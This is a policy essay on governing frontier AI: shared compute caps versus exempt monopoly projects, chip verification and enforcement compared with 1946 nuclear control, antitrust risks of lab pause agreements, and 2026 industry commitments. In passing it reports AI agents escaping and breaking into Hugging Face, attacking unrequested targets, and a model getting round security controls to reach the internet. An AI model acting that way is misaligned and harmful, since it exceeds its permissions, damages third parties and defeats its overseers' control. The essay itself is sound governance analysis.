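Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the 1959 channel cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each major step, and the project would have to make a positive case that the step was safe.

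Hastings-Woodhouse also asks the leaders to keep open the option of abandoning the race, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. Hadshar and Davidson warn that if a government centralises AI development partly to beat China, slowing down might become politically harder, even with a bigger lead. Officials would have to tell the public that a project it had funded to win the race should now stop.

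The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because it continued after the United States had lost its only serious rival. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but work on the American bomb went on while the war against Japan continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience.

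MAGIC's founders would instruct it to build AI as safely as possible, not as soon as possible, so halting development would be part of its normal work. That makes it the design most likely to use a monopoly in the way the argument requires, but it also needs the most international agreement.

### Why exempt anyone?

The usual reason for capping compute is that nobody knows how to build much more powerful AI safely. If that is right, an international consortium exempt from the cap doesn't know either, and physical security and clearances won't change that. If exceeding the cap could be catastrophic, the consortium could cause a catastrophe too. A cap low enough to exceed safely would avoid this problem, but other countries would then ask why they can't exceed it as well.

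A monopoly does at least reduce the number of attempts. If each of n projects has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each project independently has a 10% chance of causing disaster, five projects carry a 41% risk and one carries 10%. But if the chance is 90%, a single project is almost as likely to end in disaster as five. And if all the projects use the same flawed methods, they would tend to fail together, so cutting their number would help much less. Having fewer developers helps most when careful developers usually succeed, which critics of the exemption doubt.

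Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC with two others, now argues for a ban with no exempt project. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls on every country to prohibit superintelligence at home and help prevent it elsewhere, because Miotti sees no technical solution in sight that would keep humans in control of it. MIRI takes the same position, and the first article of its draft agreement forbids members to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory work towards it.

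Hausenloy and colleagues reply that a project allowed to exceed a limit doesn't have to do so, and that without rivals it can wait and learn. MAGIC would begin with abilities that already exist and go further only after proving its models safe. Some level of ability may also be too dangerous for companies to build and sell, but tolerable in an isolated laboratory that never connects the model to the internet. An exemption up to that level could teach researchers things they couldn't learn under a common cap, though nobody should build anything beyond it.

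Nobody knows how much room there is between those limits, or whether there is any. MAGIC could predict dangerous abilities from compute no better than MIRI can, so it would rely on requiring proof that a design is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little evidence that provably safe designs will work. If MAGIC never obtained such proofs, its systems would stay at today's level of ability indefinitely, and the result would be close to a shared cap plus a research institute.

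The other designs can't use this reply in the same way. Intelsat for AGI would first train larger models than anyone else, then slow down when it decided to. The commission's national project would exist to reach AGI as fast as possible. For both, the exemption is a way to go faster, so the objection applies fully unless something external can stop the project. One solution, in Bilge's treaty, is to put a ceiling on the exempt laboratory too. Its scientists could study models that nobody else may build, but they couldn't exceed the ceiling on their own judgement.

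## What would each arrangement have to detect and punish?

A shared cap or a sanctioned monopoly would matter only if governments knew where the advanced chips were, noticed forbidden training, and responded before a breakout succeeded. A breakout is a secret or open attempt to pass the limit before others can react. States have no police force above them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that they mostly enforce arms control by reciprocity, with each side complying because cheating would lead the other to stop complying.

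### Finding chips and watching what they do

Scher and colleagues would find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. New chips are easier to track, from the factory onwards. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each side would assume the other was hiding some chips. The danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. At 40% utilisation, about 40,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in a year. A country with as many chips as the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025 could declare 99% of them and still hide more than enough for that run.

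In declared data centres, inspectors have to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors work beside the staff, question them and examine the hardware, which would make a secret run about as hard as taking off from an airport unseen by the control tower. That seems right for declared sites, but the chance of finding a hidden one depends on its size. Katzke and Futerman think a data centre big enough for superintelligence would be easy to spot during construction, but they warn that this could change if developers spread training over many sites or need much less compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the 40,000 hidden chips needed at the start would fall to about 620 after four years.

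Several unreliable methods can together be enough to deter cheating. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project would together have a 66% chance, more than the 58% that deterred cheating in the example based on Carlsmith's figures. But the methods may fail together, because a government that can disguise a building can probably also falsify its electricity records and keep its scientists quiet.

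### Where the two arrangements differ

| | Shared cap | Sanctioned monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful sites working near the line | Every developer that can afford to reach the cap | The project, and any outsiders working just below their own limit |
| How clear a violation looks | Often unclear, unless the cap bans all frontier work | Clear if outsiders may not own large clusters, otherwise much as under a cap |
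| Reward for breaking out | A lead over everyone, from a level start | A chance to catch the project and escape dependence on it |
| Value of stealing the leader's models | Small, because rivals are at about the same level | Large, because the thief gains most of the project's lead |
| Who must consent | Every state that could train above the cap | For a national project, one government; for a worldwide one, every state that could compete with it |

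Inspectors have a harder job when many developers work close to a cap, because a training run might be slightly too large or continue an earlier run under another name. More sites also mean more false alarms. If inspectors wrongly suspect any given site once in a hundred years, fifty sites will produce a false alarm every two years on average, and some of those will become accusations between nuclear powers. Under a monopoly, any outsider's run above the limit is illegal, so inspectors don't have to determine its purpose.

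That advantage shrinks if outsiders may own large clusters and train up to a limit set for them. Intelsat for AGI would limit its members' training but not their chips, so several companies could lawfully own data centres big enough to break the limit. MIRI's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would make a large run as suspicious as a monopoly with the same limit would. A large run is a clear sign of a violation only if few sites can lawfully operate near the limit, and governments can arrange that either by banning frontier work or by giving it to one project.

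A monopoly also gives the states outside it more reason to defect. Lawfare warns that coming second in an AI race could mean annihilation if war broke out with the winner, and a state that accepts a rival's monopoly agrees to come second. In Carlsmith's example, suppose a country values its rival's order at 0.2 and a shared one at 0.6. Under a shared cap with a 10% chance of extinction, compliance is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, more than the 0.5 the country would get from a successful rush. If the rival instead runs the only project, equally safely, compliance is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, but racing the project on even terms is worth 0.29. The excluded country would rather race, even though racing would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 55%.

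The project's backers could respond by offering the excluded country better terms, worth at least 0.32 to it instead of 0.2. They could also get so far ahead that the country no longer wants to race, which with these numbers happens once its chance of winning falls below about 24%. The country might then look for other ways to stop the project.

### Why the planners of 1946 preferred ownership

The idea that a monopoly makes cheating easier to see dates from the first months of the nuclear age. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) advised the American government on how to prevent an atomic arms race in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but after seven weeks they agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security while countries ran their own atomic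 programmes.

The problem arose because peaceful and military nuclear work shared most of the same steps. A country could mine uranium, enrich it and make plutonium for power stations, then use the material in bombs. If treaties allowed these steps for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to judge what a government intended. Countries would still compete for uranium and technical skill, and each would fear that the others were cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

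The inspectors would also have a miserable job. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 of them, and they would have to check people as well as instruments, including where scientists and probably students worked. They would be foreigners with special privileges, questioning a country's citizens and looking into its industrial secrets, and every question would imply that its government might be lying. Some officials would obstruct or bribe them. The report predicted that few able people would want such work, and called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

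Even good inspectors would fall behind if they only inspected, because atomic science was changing quickly and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The controlling agency had to know at least as much as anyone trying to deceive it, so it had to do research and run plants itself.

Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only it could study atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors. The Authority would lease them fuel treated to make it hard to use in a bomb, and its engineers would have the right to visit under the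 leases.

This division would make a violation obvious, because anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. The report called this a "red light". Inspectors would still have to search for secret mines and plants, but they would no longer have to prove that a lawful plant was serving an unlawful purpose. The inspectors would also run the most advanced plants in the world, a much more attractive job than policing.

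The Authority would have no army able to protect its property. Because a country might seize the plants on its own soil, the report proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries. If one country seized its share, the others would have similar facilities and could do the same.

MAGIC's single laboratory would lack this protection, because the host country could seize the most capable models in the world. Having laboratories in several countries would restore the balance but make the models easier to steal.

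### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishments. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Acheson–Lilienthal report had left them out to avoid suggesting that the United States mistrusted the Soviet Union.

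Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences, among them possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and obstructing its work. The treaty would fix the penalties in advance, and no member of the Security Council could veto them. Baruch wanted punishment to be swift because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and a long debate could use up the time left to stop it.

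Baruch proposed that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first, considering controls afterwards and keeping the veto. Either order required one side to take a risk before it knew whether the other would keep its word. The Soviet Union later offered permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where it held a veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, so they went no further.

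Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The United States feared the Soviet army in Europe and wanted to keep its bombs until it had firm guarantees. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes.

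This is a bad precedent for any AI monopoly that needs China's consent. The state that was behind preferred to catch up rather than depend on an authority it expected its rival to dominate. But this is only one case, and the two governments already had little trust in each other.

### What inspection achieved afterwards

The world ended up with national programmes under inspection, the arrangement the report had advised against. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but doesn't own the industry. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that by then uranium had proved too common for anyone to control all the mines. The United States had also begun to share nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. France, India and Pakistan received help meant for peaceful use and went on to build weapons.

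Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty also did little to restrain the American and Soviet arsenals, and countries produced well over 50,000 nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

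Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Inspection deserves only part of the credit, because American protection also made it safer for countries such as Germany and Japan to do without a bomb. But the 1946 report was too pessimistic about what inspection could contribute when countries had other reasons to hold back.

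Inspection helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but at least four countries still built their first bomb after 1968. One of them, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons. A similar result for AI would slow a race considerably, but it would not be enough if one successful breakout could kill everyone.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A treaty capping AI might lack that advantage, because it would have to restrain the leaders first, whereas the NPT restrained latecomers after the leaders had already raced.

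Inspection has been less common outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after signing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws close parallels between the difficulties of that convention and those of verifying AI. The parallel seems strongest for research into better AI methods, while large training runs are more like nuclear plants.

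### Chips and software are not uranium

The 1946 plan depended on the fact that nobody can make an atomic bomb without uranium, or plutonium made from it, in amounts that have stayed fairly stable. (The report also covered thorium, which can be turned into bomb material with the help of uranium.) The IAEA has for decades treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. By contrast, the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model is unknown and keeps falling.

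There may also be much less time to respond. Baruch expected up to a year's warning after a country seized a plant. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months. With all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, it would need about nine days. Coordinating so many chips would be hard, and developing a new kind of model also takes experiments, but other countries couldn't count on a year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that leaving chips in place makes a breakout too quick, but their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more.

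An inspector can discover a plutonium theft by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy an AI model without removing anything. Gibbons, quoting two other experts, notes that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful, improvable model to the public. Once copies are circulating, inspectors can only try to control the chips that run them.

AI is also worth far more to ordinary business than atomic energy was in 1946. Taking over the uranium mines would have disturbed few companies, whereas a body that owned every large cluster of chips would own much of the cloud-computing industry. Zaidi and Dafoe add that beyond a certain number, additional nuclear weapons have less strategic value. A country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious level of AI at which a government would feel it had enough.

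Advanced chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Very few countries can make them, whereas many have uranium deposits, and today's chips will be obsolete within years. A coalition that controls the factories can therefore come to control most of the useful chips as old ones wear out, although it would still need to find any that are hidden.

Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on when arms control works. It is easiest when military uses of a technology look different from civilian ones, and when the technology is not already used throughout the economy and the armed forces. General AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence could meet both, especially if governments kept its training clusters separate from the chips their armies use. That separation is possible but would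 take deliberate planning, because the same chips can train a model or run one.

Inspections also have to show that a country is complying without exposing so much that they endanger its security. Under a shared cap, many developers would have to let inspectors near their most valuable work, although each government could insist on inspecting its rivals in return. Under a monopoly, an excluded state would have to open its own data centres without being able to inspect the project it fears most.

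### What the penalties could do

Losing access to chips is the obvious penalty for misusing them. Scher and colleagues propose denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement, and using diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions against violators. An embargo leaves a country with the chips it already has, so it works too slowly to stop a breakout. It is also a weaker threat once it is in place. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has less left to withhold, though it could offer to lift the restrictions in return for compliance.

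Countries may also fail to punish a violation they know about. The Syrian government killed civilians with chemical weapons and, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes, faced minimal consequences. Baruch tried to solve this with penalties fixed in advance and no veto. An agreement led by the United States and China would struggle to do the same, because the main penalty for either of them cheating would be that the other stopped complying too.

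Legal liability works best inside a country, where a court can fine a company, close its data centre or imprison its managers. The fine has to be large if inspectors miss most violations. Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to a company if it goes undetected and nothing if it is caught, and inspectors catch 30% of such runs. The fine then has to exceed $23 billion to make cheating unprofitable. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race may cheat anyway, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Courts also have little power over foreign governments. Baruch suggested punishing individuals, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg, but those trials followed a complete military victory.

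*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on sabotage instead. If one state tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would use spies or hackers to disrupt its training, and could attack its data centres if that failed. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The paper calls this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It needs neither a treaty nor inspectors, but each government would have to decide, from whatever its spies reported, when a rival had gone too far, and a mistake could start a war.

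Sabotage can also drive dangerous work into secrecy. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger secret programme, which inspectors later failed to find. The attack delayed one route to a bomb but made the next one harder to monitor.

A monopoly is more likely than a shared cap to provoke an attack before anyone has broken a rule. Katzke and Futerman list three circumstances in which a state could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war: it keeps the work secret, its rivals don't understand what it is doing, or they think they can still win. The third no longer applies once the project's lead is big enough to make racing look hopeless. A rival that no longer expects to catch up may decide to attack the project's data centres instead, and may wrongly expect the fighting to stay limited.

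Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that this danger depends on what rivals believe, even if AI never gives anyone such an advantage. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a lead to threaten their survival. A public promise, like the sovereignty promise in the Intelsat for AGI plan, might help because breaking it would damage America's reputation. But that damage could seem trivial to a government that had become far more powerful than all the others. Its leaders might also be replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest still think reassurance could work, because a rival doesn't need to be certain of its safety to prefer peace. A shared cap needs less reassurance, since it tries to prevent anyone from gaining such a lead.

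### If a great power refuses to join

The United States and China, acting together, could probably enforce either arrangement on everyone else. They could offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined, and cut off those that refused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has gone further, arguing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries stopped without restraining anyone else, another country would catch up with today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

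A coalition without the United States could do very little, because American companies hold so many of the chips. A coalition without China could do more, because the United States and its partners control most of the supply of advanced chips and could slow China down by withholding them. But this wouldn't stop China, which already has far more than the 40,000 H100-equivalents needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in a year.

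A shared cap would then hold back only its members. They could keep it while they were ahead, but once China approached their level they would have to raise the cap, accept second place or try to stop China by force. They could delay that choice by setting the cap a little above the best Chinese models and raising it only as those improved. This could slow the members to China's pace, but they would need to know what China had built, including anything it kept secret.

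A monopoly doesn't hold its members back in the same way, because the project can keep building while China stays out. But the project would still be racing China. It could enforce its rules at home and on countries that depend on its chips, while against China it would have only the tools available in any other race.

A great power can also join an agreement and later leave it. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. A country with a million H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks, so an AI agreement with the same clause would need to keep inspectors beside the chips until the notice period ended.

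## Can rival companies keep to limits without a state behind them?

Inspections, embargoes and fines depend on governments, and by December 2026 no government had set a shared cap. But in the second half of that year, the leading American AI companies promised and proposed restraint, and occasionally practised it. No law required them to slow their research, so their behaviour is the closest thing so far to a test of voluntary limits among many developers.

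### From a conditional statement to a plan

In June Anthropic, through its Anthropic Institute, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic thought a useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. They would also have to agree on what would trigger and end the pause, and who would decide.

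This was a prediction about Anthropic's own conduct, and it committed the company to nothing until its rivals moved. Every laboratory could adopt the same policy and still go on racing while it waited for evidence about the others, as in a stag hunt. Public appeals don't supply that evidence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in large training runs. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed and no laboratory paused.

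"Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A copy of the list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios, OpenAI helped shape the wording.

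The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down, and because they signed as employees, the statement did not bind their employers. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later.

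Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and because the agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked together on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became that capable could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

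His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly an employee's access would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei proposed this but could not deliver it, and he expected parts of it to need government help.
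- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. This too was only a proposal.

This approach would pace development without halting it or setting a fixed compute cap. Companies would take as long as they needed to make each model safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. Unlike a FLOP limit, this allows for better methods, but it relies on judgement rather than a number, and companies under commercial pressure may be too lenient in deciding that their models are safe.

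### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Six days later their customers sued.

American law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification, and an agreement to restrict output is a standard example. If three cement makers agree to close a kiln each, cement becomes scarcer and buyers pay more, and a court won't ask whether the makers had a good reason. Laboratories that agree to delay their next models are also withholding products that competition would have produced.

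Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk varies with the design. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on that model, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control.

| How the companies arrange it | Antitrust risk | Weakness as a restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
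| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate, since one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product | Depends on the auditor's access and powers |
| All sign one agreement to pause | High, possibly illegal per se | Holds only if members can detect and punish cheating |

The promises, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause work are therefore also the best evidence against the companies, because they all help to prove that there was an agreement. Slowing down alone is legally safest for a laboratory, but in Gan's model it reduces the risk much less than a common rule does.

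The suit is a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, filed on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four of them pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the three public replies, and argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

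Their lawyers object to private agreements between the companies, but not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Nick Rowley, who leads the case, argues that leaving AI safety to deals between profit-seeking companies could itself get people killed.

The companies' obvious defence is that they made no agreement. Four executives publicly praising the same idea is weaker evidence than a signed timetable, and a company that independently decides to delay a model has not conspired. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly lobby the government, under the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, and much of Amodei's essay calls for government action. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if talks between the companies produced dates or limits.

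Safety might not work as a defence if a court found an agreement. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected this as an attack on the law's basic assumption that competition is good. Frontier AI may be different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. However, a company can't rely on a judge accepting that distinction.

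The companies might be able to afford the damages from an antitrust suit. Suppose an illegal agreement cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for a year. The damages would be $240 million, which antitrust law would triple to $720 million. By comparison, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Years of litigation, further suits and a possible court order to abandon the agreement might deter the companies more than the damages.

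No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if the court quickly dismissed the case because the companies had no agreement, that wouldn't settle whether they may lawfully make one.

### An exemption, and whom it would serve

Amodei asked only that the government either mediate safety talks between laboratories or stay out of them and issue a waiver for certain kinds of conversation. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework but didn't think the companies had to wait for an exemption or a new law.

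The government could reduce the legal risk in several ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for AI safety work. New guidance could explain when a pause would get the more lenient test, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives those who follow them an antitrust defence. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that stop to comply with a law aren't conspiring.

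Critics suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. Karpf adds in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's worries were not serious enough for him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

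The suspicion that an agreement among leading companies to slow down would be collusion has a sound economic basis. The companies could spend less on research and keep charging for the models they already had. But if the agreement binds only the leaders, others can catch up, so it protects the leaders only if it also holds newcomers back. The objection therefore applies mainly to agreements about training schedules and release dates. An antitrust exemption that covered only test results, security failures and methods of oversight would give the companies much less opportunity to collude, but it would also do much less to end the race.

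The companies reply that restraint costs them money. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. These sacrifices are real but hard to measure, and they don't prove that an exemption would be safe. Felstead wants the law to allow safety agreements, but with conditions to stop companies from using them to hide ordinary collusion.

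### What governments did

The US government had delayed frontier models before Amodei asked for a slowdown. Nolan reports that in the summer the Trump administration's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use the models, not what the companies could train, but they show that the government can hold back a product.

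The Trump administration took a gentler approach to general rules. In June President Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished by the August deadline, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. Some members of Congress wanted stronger measures. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) backed the July statement and called for mandatory rules.

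Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a conspiracy. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

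The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. A company could satisfy all four layers and still train as fast as its chips allowed. Amodei called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu.

There was also some progress on Amodei's third step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he welcomes White House efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it wouldn't limit either country's AI.

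Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. That list does not include a shared cap, but the compact could still help a later one, because governments that had agreed to disclosure and independent checks would already have some of the means to verify it.

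### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators, at least in form. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators.

The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR published this disagreement, as an outside evaluator should. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted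 to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable aim. However, rivals can't check the missing evidence themselves, and a conditional promise to slow down depends on rivals being convinced.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish its conclusions, but it has no legal power to stop a training run.

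On 30 November Amodei announced several more measures, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January to improve security and alignment, though no incident had forced the delay. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones.

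OpenAI's delays mostly followed failures. It paused after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it delayed training its most powerful models because one of them had got round security controls to reach the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

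| Company | Did or committed to | Only proposed or endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a delay of at least six weeks, a pause in general releases, a 14-day research wait and the accord's controls | Slowing or pausing if others verifiably do; legal speed limits; coordination among democracies and with China |
| OpenAI | Delays to training after incidents, and the accord's controls | Limits on superintelligence that change over time, and shared safety standards |
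| Google | The accord's controls | Amodei's September proposals, which DeepMind's Demis Hassabis welcomed |
| SpaceXAI | The accord's controls, which Musk signed for xAI | Amodei's September proposals, which Musk welcomed |
| Meta | The accord's controls | None as a company, though its chief scientist signed the July statement |

No two companies had announced a common limit on training or capability by early December. Anthropic had also become less supportive of a pause. In June it said it expected to pause if others did, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The two positions can be reconciled, because the June statement concerned a temporary pause under strict conditions. But a rival deciding whether to pause first would have less reason to expect Anthropic to follow.

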